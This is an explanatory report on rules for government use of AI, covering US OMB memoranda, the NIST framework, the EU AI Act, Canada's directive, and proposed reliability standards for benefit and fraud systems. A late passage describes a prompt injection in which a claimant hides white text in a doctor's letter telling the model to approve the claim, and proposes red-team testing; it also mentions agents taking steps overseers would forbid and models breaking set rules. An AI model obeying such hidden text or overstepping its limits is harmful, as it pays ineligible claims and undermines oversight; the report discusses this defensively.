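# Rules for government use of AI: proposed standards of reliability, alignment and safety

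## How governments use AI and what makes a rule binding

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit claims, look for fraud, summarise medical records, identify suspects, draft documents and plan military operations. Some of this work is clerical, and a mistake wastes a few minutes of an official's time, but some of it helps to decide whether a person receives an income or a visa, or is visited by the police. That person cannot choose to deal with another government instead. Legislatures, presidents and purchasing agencies have therefore begun to write rules for governments' own use of AI, as well as rules for companies.

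### What public bodies use AI for

Most US federal agencies must post their uses of AI online each year and report them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions. The 2025 use case inventory has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447, NASA 425, Veterans Affairs 367, Energy 340 and Justice 314. Agencies classed 445 entries as high-impact, meaning roughly that the AI's output is a main basis for a decision with significant effects. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of those.

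An entry is a purpose for which an agency uses AI, regardless of volume, so a model that scores a million claims and a pilot with ten users each count once. The growth figures also need careful reading. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis of the same data by the think tank Brookings, puts the rise over 2024 at 69%, while Government Executive reports 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 count of 1,757. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 without much change in what it does. Its spokeswoman attributed the jump to new reporting requirements, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Excluding NASA, the government still added about 1,000 uses.

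The total of 3,611 undercounts some government uses of AI and includes others that are not in operation. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and any AI inside a national security system, so military planning does not appear. Agencies may also report twenty everyday uses, such as sorting email and generating code, collectively rather than individually. The list also includes projects that agencies have yet to launch and others (about 9%) that they have retired. Of the entries that give a stage, nearly 60% are pilots or still in preparation. Perhaps a third of the total is in full operation.

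Agencies' uses of AI follow their missions. Brookings found that 170 of the Justice Department's uses support law enforcement, and that about half of the Social Security Administration's much shorter list concerns services and benefits. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes two high-stakes health programmes. REACH VET, at Veterans Affairs, uses health records to predict which veterans are at raised risk of suicide, so that clinicians can contact them. The WISeR Model, which Medicare's administrators planned as a trial, would use AI to speed up prior authorisation, in which the insurer approves a treatment before paying for it. An error in REACH VET can mean that nobody calls a veteran in danger, and an error in WISeR can delay or block necessary care.

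Governments also use AI on their own staff and paperwork. Two tools at the Administration for Children and Families pick out job descriptions and grants that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes, FedScoop reports. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, sought to remove obstacles to using more AI in federal hiring. It said that tools that help evaluate applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

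Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, has spread fastest. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the number of generative uses reported by eleven agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the major agencies reported giving a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, officials commonly use such tools to ask research questions, summarise documents, write first drafts, transcribe meetings and revise text.

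Other countries use AI in similar ways. Canada's immigration department runs software that sorts visitor visa applications and approves the eligibility of the most routine ones, leaving the rest to officers. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. The wider scandal, in which the authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, led the Dutch cabinet to resign in January 2021.

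### The instruments that can bind an agency

A binding rule is one that an agency must follow, unlike advice, which it may decline. Five kinds of instrument can create a binding rule.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | The legislature, by a new statute; in many countries a court, on constitutional grounds | Advancing American AI Act (2022) |
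| Regulation | An agency, under powers from a statute | The agency, usually after public comment; the legislature; a court | Federal Acquisition Regulation, on government purchasing |
| Executive directive | A president, cabinet or central management office | The same office or its next occupant, often at once | M-25-21, OMB's memorandum of April 2025 on agency use of AI |
| Contract clause | The purchasing agency and the vendor | The two together; often the government alone, by ending the contract | The AI purchasing terms of the General Services Administration |
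| Treaty | States | Each state for itself, by withdrawing on notice | Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) |

In American and British usage, a "regulation" is a rule that an agency or minister writes under a statute. A European Union regulation, such as the AI Act of 2024, is closer to a statute because the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it together, and it applies directly to public bodies and companies in every member state.

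In the United States, executive directives contain much of the detail and are the easiest rules to undo. President Biden signed an order with over 100 requirements for agencies in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. OMB issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024 and replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. In July 2025, GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) counted 94 current government-wide requirements from five statutes, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. GAO classifies the memoranda as "guidance", which is misleading for M-25-21 because agencies must follow it. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes M-25-21 as binding.

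A statute that backs a directive limits what the next president can do. The inventory requirement began in an executive order in December 2020. Congress wrote it into law two years later, and it has now outlasted two changes of administration. The AI in Government Act of 2020 likewise required OMB to issue a memorandum on agency use, so the Trump administration could not rescind Biden's memorandum without replacing it, although it had wide freedom over what the replacement said. M-25-21 also covers independent regulatory agencies, which the 2020 order left out, because the statutory definition of an agency includes them.

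A rule can bind an agency without giving anyone outside it a legal claim. M-25-21, whose full title is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), expressly creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed because an agency ignored it must rely on some other law in court. The memorandum also leaves national security systems to separate policies. One of these is a presidential memorandum of June 2026. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to guard advanced models and data centres against foreign adversaries.

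Governments can make rules for AI binding by writing them into purchase contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central buyer, drafted AI-specific terms, took public comments and made some of the changes that industry groups had requested. The terms took effect on 19 October 2026, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Such clauses mainly bind the vendor, but they also bind the agency where it accepts limits on how it may use the product. Treaties bind officials less directly. The Council of Europe's convention covers public authorities only in states that ratify it, and those states will often need domestic law to give it effect.

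Many countries have not adopted binding AI rules. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) examined AI policy in general across 135 countries. Where a country had an active framework on a topic, the framework was binding in 58% of cases in the Global North and 22% in the Global South. There was evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases worldwide. Fewer than one country in five requires its government to disclose its own algorithmic systems.

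### Voluntary guidance and the NIST framework

An organisation can ignore voluntary guidance without breaking a rule. The best-known American example of such guidance is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body in the Department of Commerce. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 statute, but its use is optional for organisations of every size and sector.

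The first part of the framework describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control. The second part divides the work into four functions. "Govern" means setting policies and responsibilities across the organisation, and "map" means establishing what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. The framework sets no minimum standard that a system must meet, so an agency could work through all four functions, record that it accepts the risk, and still deploy a model that errs on one claim in five.

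A statute, directive or contract can make the framework binding by requiring agencies or vendors to follow it. Whoever revises the framework then also changes what those agencies or vendors must do. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revision is in progress.

The AI Playbook for the UK Government, published in February 2025, is also guidance. It gives civil servants ten principles, including meaningful human control at the right stage. The OECD argues that documents like this make cautious officials more willing to act, because each team does not have to work out for itself what the formal rules mean.

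### Reliability, alignment and safety

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct results under the conditions in which an agency uses it, including rare and hostile ones. NIST uses the definition in an international standard, under which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Alignment is whether a system pursues the aims its legitimate overseers intend, including when nobody is watching. Safety is whether using the system endangers people's lives, health, property or surroundings.

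A hypothetical benefits office illustrates the difference between reliability and alignment. Its examiners wrongly refused 200 of the 1,000 old claims on file. Model A learned to predict the examiners' decisions and matches them on 990 claims. It is highly reliable at the wrong task, since the office's legal duty is to decide who is entitled, and it gets roughly 200 claims wrong. Model B is designed to apply the legal test, which is the right task, but it is not very reliable and gets 150 claims wrong. If the office tests both models against its old decisions, A scores 99% and B scores at most 95%, which it reaches only if all its errors match the examiners' errors. The office would therefore buy A, even though B decides more claims correctly.

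Safety depends on what happens after a refusal. Even Model B may do little damage if a trained official reviews every refusal before any payment stops, but a model with far fewer errors can still be unsafe if a refusal immediately cuts off a person's income.

### Agents, frontier models and bought systems

Models A and B each produce an answer and stop. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or changing records. Given the same claim, an agent might fetch the medical file, write to the doctor, update the record and issue the payment, and a mistake at the second step can carry through to the fourth. The agent also chooses its own intermediate steps, and it may choose one that its overseers would have forbidden. Many agents run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models currently available, which a few companies train and sell for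 many purposes. Tests on benefit claims examine only a small part of what such a model can do. Terminology is also changing. In a draft report on attacks against agents, NIST (2026) refers to "super intelligence (SI)" systems where its earlier publications used "AI".

Agencies mostly buy these systems. Contractors worked on 72% of the deployed uses for which Brookings could tell who did the work, and more than half of all entries in the inventory give no details of development. Unlike the team that built the model, a buyer sees only the inputs, the outputs and whatever documents the vendor supplies, so it may not know what data went into the model, which versions failed or what changed last week. The vendor may treat its training data and test results as trade secrets, and it may update the model after the agency has finished testing.

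Even when an agency builds its own AI system, the developers may be unable to explain why it flagged a particular person. With an ordinary database query, an administrator can trace the logic behind an odd result step by step. In-house developers can at least inspect, probe and retrain the model, while a buyer usually needs the vendor's permission or help to do so.

Disputes over rules for government AI involve three questions. The first is what the rules require, and whether they are clear enough for an official to tell when a system falls short. The second is whether agencies can meet the requirements and outsiders can check, when vendors hold so much of the evidence. The third is whether the rules should be binding. A binding rule can delay a useful system as easily as a harmful one, but guidance lets the agency that wants to use a system decide whether to comply.

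## Which uses are covered and what agencies must do

Under M-25-21, an official who wants to use an AI system must first decide whether the use is high-impact. If it is, the agency must follow and document seven minimum practices or stop using the system. For other uses, the agency has only general duties, such as listing the use in its AI inventory. Agencies classified about one in eight of their 2025 inventory entries as high-impact, so the seven practices don't apply to most federal AI.

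### What counts as high-impact

OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for what an agency decides or does, and this has a legal, binding, material or otherwise significant effect on any of the following:

- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
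- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including high-value property and classified information.

An official therefore has to judge how serious the effect is and how far the decision rests on the AI's output. The seriousness will usually be easier to judge. OMB neither defines "principal" nor offers a way to measure it, such as how often staff depart from the output. The definition requires only "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one, and a risk score can count even if the official also reads the file. OMB adds that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But it explains in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive field and still fall outside the definition if its output is not a principal basis for the decision.

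OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. The table gives a selection.

| Field | Uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact |
|---|---|
| Health care | Diagnosis, patient risk assessment, treatment, allocating care under public insurance |
| Law enforcement | Identifying suspects, forecasting crime, matching faces or fingerprints, monitoring social media |
| Immigration | Risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek to enter or stay |
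| Benefits | Deciding claims, checking continued eligibility, detecting fraud, setting penalties |
| Federal employment | Screening applicants, pay, promotion, discipline, dismissal |
| Speech | Blocking, hiding or limiting the reach of protected speech |
| Translation | Translating where the reply is legally binding or the exchange directly informs a decision |

The presumption is weaker than the list suggests. It applies to AI in these categories "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an official has to answer the difficult question of whether the AI plays that role before the list can help. The earlier M-24-10, which OMB published as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was not circular in this way. Its presumption covered AI that agencies used to "control or significantly influence" the outcome in a listed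 field.

The older presumption was also harder for agencies to set aside. Only the chief AI officer could decide that a listed use fell outside the definition, and only after a documented risk assessment of that system in its context. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" can make this decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer may overrule the official, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the decision.

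Agencies run this step very differently. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* compared about twenty of the compliance plans that agencies had to publish by 30 September 2025. The Department of Energy had a working group and a checklist, and the Department of Transportation had a committee that advises on safety, rights and security. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Export-Import Bank and the Federal Housing Finance Agency reported no high-impact uses. That may well be accurate for small bodies that decide few individual cases, but outsiders cannot confirm it without seeing how each use affects decisions.

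OMB's M-25-21 does not cover software that follows only rules written by people, including robotic process automation, which repeats clerical steps such as copying data between forms. Even a short statistical formula is covered, however, if its weights come from data. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) gives the example of a health-risk score at Veterans Affairs that uses logistic regression, a standard method much older than modern AI.

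This exclusion depends on the technology, regardless of the harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly over the year and treated any mismatch with their reported earnings as an overpayment. It raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people. A US agency could run the same scheme without having to follow any of the minimum practices, because the scheme applied a fixed rule.

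The agencies of the US Intelligence Community do not have to classify their uses or follow the practices, although OMB encourages them to. M-25-21 also does not cover national security systems, but the Department of Defense as a whole is not exempt. For example, a Department of Defense personnel tool that is not part of a national security system is still subject to the practices. M-25-21 also excludes most basic and applied research, and it exempts small pilots from the practices if they meet certain conditions.

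### The seven minimum practices

Suppose the benefits office from the earlier example buys Model B from a vendor and uses it to recommend which claims to refuse. Officials follow the recommendations closely enough that the use is high-impact. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices for high-impact systems.

The first practice is testing before deployment, though OMB doesn't set a passing score. The office should keep on file a test plan, the results, the benefits it expects and a plan for reducing the risks it found. The tests must reflect expected real use, so claims from one quiet month would be a poor sample.

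The vendor may refuse to hand over the model, its code or its training data. The office must then test from the outside, and OMB suggests two methods:

- The office sends claims to the vendor's service and compares the answers with the correct ones.
- The office gives the vendor a set of test claims, and the vendor runs them and reports the results.

Sending claims to the service leaves the office in control. If the vendor runs the test, the office has to trust the vendor's report, and the vendor gets the test claims, which it could use to train the next version. In its purchasing advice, OMB tells agencies to check that vendors have not trained on test data. Neither method shows what data the vendor originally used to train the model.

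The impact assessment comes second, and it is the longest document in the file. It must contain:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process;
- a summary of the data behind the system, and why the data and the model suit the task;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with any planned safeguards;
- a schedule for reassessment, including after significant changes;
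- costs and expected savings;
- the findings of an independent reviewer;
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

The reviewer works inside the agency but must have had no part in developing the system. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs, who may accept the risk anyway. An agency that buys its system will probably find the data summary the hardest part. Under M-24-10, agencies that could not obtain the data had to get enough description from the vendor to complete the record. M-25-21 requires the summary but has no such fallback.

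Third, the office has to monitor the system in use. Its file should contain dated test results and human reviews, a log of changes to the model or to the mix of claims, and a note of what the office did about each problem. If Model B made more errors on disability claims after an update, the file should show when the office noticed. OMB requires this testing and review only "where feasible" and sets no interval. M-24-10 required a human review at least once a year, with a new test in real conditions.

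The fourth practice is training. The office needs records showing that the people who use Model B have learned to interpret its output and act on it. The training must be specific to the system, so a general course on AI would not be enough. The fifth practice is human oversight. The office needs a written account of who can overrule or stop the model and, where practicable, a fail-safe. For instance, it might keep paying a claimant until an official confirms the refusal.

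The sixth practice gives people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The office can use an existing appeals process if it adapts the process to cover decisions made with AI. The seventh practice is getting feedback from users and the public. The file should show how people could comment, perhaps through a survey or a hearing, and how the office used their comments.

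The practices require officials to measure the error rate, show it to a reviewer and sign for it, but they do not limit it. An office could have all of these documents and still run a model that decides 150 of every 1,000 claims wrongly. M-25-21 requires an agency to stop using a system whose risks it cannot properly reduce, but the agency judges whether it has reduced them enough.

### Where the practices came from

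Friedler and Selbst offer an explanation for this emphasis on procedure. Their account is partly an insider's, because Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, worked in the Biden White House and contributed to M-24-10. It begins in 2014, when a coalition of civil rights groups published principles for the use of "big data" and researchers held their first meeting on fairness in machine learning. Companies and governments then issued their own principles. When scholars compared 84 such documents in 2019, more than half included transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy.

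In October 2022 the White House science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding paper that described practices as well as principles. A year later President Biden ordered OMB to require agencies to follow several of those practices. Friedler and Selbst compare the two texts and find that some of the wording on testing is identical. They also note that the OMB text, unlike the voluntary NIST framework, specifies which effects on people an agency must guard against.

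Friedler and Selbst call the OMB memoranda "intermediate instruments". Such an instrument is specific enough for a central office to check and general enough for every agency to follow. An agency head could not work out from a principle such as "AI should be safe" whom to appoint or what to test. Separate instructions for every use would be impractical, since federal agencies use AI for tasks as different as detecting invasive bullfrogs and estimating veterans' risk of suicide. OMB's staff cannot judge the quality of a medical model, but they can check whether the agency tested it and who signed off on it. The requirements therefore concern procedure more than results, and much depends on each agency's diligence.

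Agencies apply the same memorandum with varying diligence. In the 2024 inventory, Veterans Affairs gave a long and frank account of the risks of its suicide-risk model, REACH VET, although it had obtained extra time to comply for most of its 145 uses affecting rights or safety. The Justice Department entered "None" under key risks for every deployed use it had to assess, including, as Friedler and Selbst point out, a gunshot detection system known for false alarms.

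### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

Most of the 2024 design survived the change of administration. M-25-21 keeps the same definition of AI, the chief AI officers and the inventory, and still requires agencies to stop using a system that does not comply. The grounds for a waiver are the same, word for word, although Langevin describes the newer test as more permissive. The text shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, but Friedler and Selbst caution that some of the cuts may only be tidying.

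Three of the cuts removed duties that agencies owed to the public:

- Notice. Under M-24-10 an agency had to describe its system publicly in plain language, inform people who dealt with a service that relied on it, and notify anyone about whom the AI led to an adverse decision, such as a refused benefit.
- Opt-outs. A person could ask for a human alternative where this was practicable. Fraud detection, cybersecurity and criminal investigation were exceptions.
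- Active work against discrimination. The agency had to test whether the system performed much worse for some demographic groups, look for data that stood in for race or age, reduce harmful disparities, and stop using the system for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

M-25-21 still requires agencies to consider civil rights in the impact assessment and to monitor for breaches of civil rights law. But suppose Model B wrongly refuses 10% of eligible men and 20% of eligible women. M-24-10 required the office to look for that gap and reduce it if it was harmful, even if it was lawful. Under M-25-21, the office may decide that the gap is lawful and leave it alone. Friedler and Selbst argue that a 2025 executive order makes this more likely because it rejects the doctrine of disparate impact, under which unequal results can be unlawful even when nobody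 intended them. They consider this doctrine much more important for AI than the law on deliberate discrimination, because unequal treatment by a model is often unintended.

M-25-21 keeps the right to appeal but drops the duty to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them. An applicant may receive an ordinary refusal letter and never learn that there was a model to challenge. There was a case for trimming the requirements, since the Trump administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and with fewer bureaucratic steps, and some people who commented on the 2023 draft had already objected that its notice duties were too burdensome.

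### The European and Canadian designs

OMB considered and rejected a European design in 2024. It had received 208 written submissions on its draft, and it replied to them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Some commenters asked for a closed list of covered uses, some for risk tiers like those in the EU AI Act, and some for bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB answered that no list could cover every mission of the federal government, that risk depends heavily on context, and that its own approach was more streamlined. It refused the bans partly because M-24-10 already included an instruction to agencies not to use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. M-25-21 does not repeat that instruction, so OMB's argument against bans is now weaker.

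Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited public bodies from using AI for social scoring that leads to people being treated badly without justification or in settings unrelated to where the data came from. It also bars them from using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based on profiling or personality traits alone. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a short list of serious purposes.

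Besides the uses it bans, the Act lists high-risk uses, including decisions about who is eligible for public benefits, many police and border uses, and tools that help judges research and apply the law. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it does not materially influence a decision's outcome, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their behaviour or finances.

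The EU AI Act requires a public body to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment records how and how often the body will use the system, who will oversee it, which groups it may affect and what harm they could suffer. It also sets out what the body will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body reports the results to a national regulator, whereas a US agency normally submits its assessment only if the Office of Management and Budget asks for it. The Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits. A US agency may have to negotiate for this information in its contract.

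These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the European Parliament and the member states agreed amendments that delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Makers and users of older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030. An EU benefits office must therefore respect the bans now but need not complete the assessment yet, while a US one should already have a full file.

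Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into four levels by risk score. As Friedler and Selbst describe it, officials answer a questionnaire about the stakes, the field, the system's capabilities and how easily the department could reverse a decision. Good safeguards can lower the resulting score. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as those on peer review, notice, explanation and training. An assistant deputy minister can approve a system at Level I or II. Level III requires approval from the head of the department, and Level IV requires approval from the Treasury Board, the Canadian counterpart of OMB. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

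Departments publish these assessments, so outsiders can read the answers. Scoring leaves officials less room to argue over a single word, but it lets them offset a system's risks with safeguards. Strong safeguards take 15% off the score, so a system that scored 55% would drop below 51%, the bottom of Level III, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. The directive is still broader than M-25-21 in two ways. It covers technology that assists an official's judgment as well as technology that replaces it, and it includes systems that follow fixed rules, so it would cover a Canadian Robodebt.

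### Hard cases for the "principal basis" test

In REACH VET, a risk score prompts a clinician to review a veteran's case and perhaps call. M-24-10 named suicide-risk assessment among its presumed uses, while M-25-21 has only the general category of patient risk assessment. Choosing whom to review is itself a decision with a significant effect on health, and it rests largely on the model, because no clinician in the programme considers a veteran whom the score misses. Veterans Affairs could argue that the score is not a principal basis for anyone's care, because the programme gives clinicians only general guidelines and leaves treatment to them. But that argument applies only to care after a veteran has been selected for review.

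Veterans Affairs assessed the model's risks for the 2024 inventory. It recorded that clinicians might rely too heavily on the score, that a biased model could lead them to divide their time unfairly, and that the model's performance was declining while staff prepared an update. An agency that classed the score as only advice would not have had to record these findings.

M-25-21 may cover the use of AI to draft regulations. Suppose an agency lawyer asks a chatbot to draft a regulation that narrows eligibility for a benefit, edits the text and sends it to the agency head, who signs it. Rulemaking is not among OMB's fifteen categories, but the general definition could apply because the rule would have a binding effect on access to a government service. M-25-21 excludes regulations about other people's use of AI, but not regulations that an agency writes with AI. It is wider than M-24-10 on this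 point, because M-24-10's class of rights-impacting AI covered only decisions about a specific person or organisation.

Whether the draft is a principal basis depends on what the chatbot contributed. If it only put the lawyer's instructions into legal prose, the policy came from the lawyer. If it also proposed the income limit, or summarized 10,000 public comments in a page that officials relied on, its output may well have been a principal basis for the rule.

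People outside the agency usually cannot tell which of these happened. US agencies already use AI to draft regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific rulemakings, according to law professor Bridget Dooling's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Opponents of a rule can challenge it in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. But to argue that an agency used AI improperly, they would first have to know that it used AI, and AI-generated text can go undetected. Dooling accepts that agencies can also use AI and other outside helpers legitimately. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) argues that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their dealings with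 AI.

Keeping AI use secret is risky for agencies too. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn agency actions taken with the help of AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Requiring agencies to disclose what AI did in each rulemaking would address this concern more directly than a high-impact label, which would mostly add to the agency's internal file.

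Fraud flags are the most common kind of hard case, and detecting fraud against government services is on OMB's list. Suppose software flags 1,000 claims and an official, who makes the final decision, stops payment on 980 of them. The agency says the official's judgment is the principal basis for those decisions. The 98% acceptance rate does not disprove this, because the flags may be accurate and the official might have reached the same conclusions alone. The agency could test this by giving a second official the same 1,000 files without the flags. If that official stopped 950 payments, the flag would add little beyond choosing which files to examine. If the second official stopped only 300, the flag would account for about 680 of the stopped payments, and it would be hard to deny that it was a principal basis. M-25-21 does not require this comparison.

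Adding a nominal human does not formally take a system out of M-25-21, since a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But the agency can then easily argue that the tool only informs the person who decides. Nobody has defined "principal", and the list of presumed uses depends on the same word. OMB also encourages agencies to leave risk decisions to officials who answer for the programme's results and may therefore want the system. The Office of Personnel Management's view that hiring tools are probably not high-impact comes close to this argument, although pre-employment screening is on OMB's list.

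The other two designs make the argument harder. Under the AI Act, a listed system that profiles claimants is high-risk no matter who signs the decision, and Canada's directive applies even to tools that only assist. Both also cover more systems, including some that do little harm, and officials must do paperwork for each. OMB could close most of the gap with less paperwork by restoring the "significantly influence" wording for the listed uses and requiring a comparison of decisions with and without the AI's output before an official declares one of those uses exempt.

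## What a high reliability standard would require

OMB requires tests of high-impact systems but sets no pass mark. No single error rate would suit all the uses its memorandum covers, which include hiring, medical devices, translation and traffic control. OMB calls the seven practices "an initial baseline" and encourages agencies to add their own. But it does not require an agency to set a pass mark for each system, so an official can see the score before deciding what counts as acceptable.

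Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. If a vendor tells a benefits office only that a model is 95% accurate, the office does not know whether late answers counted as failures, whether the figure holds for handwritten forms, or whether it comes from 100 claims or 100,000.

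A usable standard might limit wrongful refusals to 1 in 1,000 eligible people, and to 1 in 500 in any group the office has named in advance, on claims like those the office receives in a normal year. The office would have to show this at 95% confidence, on claims the vendor has never seen. Similar limits would cover how often the system gives different answers to the same claim, how often people can trick it, and how often it fails to pass a claim to an official when the system's answer is likely to be wrong.

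### What an average can hide

Suppose a fraud detector screens 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. It catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags, or about 15%, are right. The detector is correct on almost 95% of all claims, but a program that never flagged anything would be correct on 99%. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of honest claims, down from 5%.

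The result also depends on how common fraud is. If 10% of the claims were fraudulent, the same detector would produce 90,000 correct flags and 45,000 false ones, so two thirds of its flags would be right. A vendor that tests the detector on claims with much more fraud than the office receives can honestly report a higher share of correct flags than the office will get.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what follows a flag. If an official spends ten minutes checking a payslip, catching 9,000 frauds may justify 49,500 false flags. If a flag stops the payment, 49,500 honest people lose their income. Pan and colleagues express this as a rough formula, in which risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They warn that most AI agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an office that looks only at average severity could miss the catastrophic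 ones.

The detector could also meet a limit on its overall error rate while wrongly flagging one group far more often than others. Suppose it wrongly flags 13% of honest claims from people with several part-time jobs, who make up a fifth of honest claimants, and 3% of other honest claims. The overall rate is still 5%, but that fifth of claimants receives more than half of the false flags.

### Repeated runs, trickery and handing over

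An applicant who submits the same form twice should get the same answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 26 airline customer-service requests and 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways and made some of the software tools fail.

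One measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which a model succeeds at a task. The score is 1 if the model always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two models could each decide 80% of claims correctly but have different scores. A model that gets the same 80% right every time scores 1. A model with an 80% chance of getting each claim right scores 0.36, and it gets a given claim right five times out of five only about a third of the time. The office can find out which kinds of claim the first model gets wrong and send those to officials, but it can't do this with the second.

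A consistent system can still be wrong. Model A, which copied the examiners' old decisions, would repeat their wrongful refusals every time.

Rabanser and colleagues found that models often failed on a rerun of a task they had already solved. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Models handled technical faults well but reworded instructions less well, which is a problem for a public office because claimants may describe the same illness in different words. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rate more closely, and they broke fewer of the rules set for them. In the airline tests, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. The evidence is limited to two benchmarks, one of them very small. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their makers have since released better ones,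 so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have narrowed.

Some people will also try to trick the system. A claimant could add white text to a doctor's letter telling the model to approve the claim, and an official looking at the page would not see it. Accuracy on ordinary claims does not show whether the system can resist such attacks, because an attacker searches for an input that works. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study. OMB lists manipulation among the risks of AI but does not tell agencies to try it in tests before deployment. A high standard could require a skilled team to spend a fixed number of days attacking the system, which would fail if any attack made it pay an ineligible claim or disclose someone's file.

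Pan and colleagues would count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and escalates to human review. How much this helps depends on whether the system is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Suppose Model B, which gets 150 of 1,000 claims wrong, refers its 200 least confident answers to officials. If its confidence tracks its accuracy, those 200 might include 120 of the errors, leaving 30 among the 800 claims it decides alone. If confidence and accuracy are unrelated, the 200 will include about 30 errors, leaving about 120.

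A model that is right on 85% of claims and reports 85% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the office choose which claims to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that on the general tasks, models' confidence scores had become better calibrated but not noticeably better at separating successes from failures. A standard would need to measure both calibration and this separation. It would also need to cap the share of claims a system can refer to officials, because a system could otherwise avoid mistakes by referring every claim.

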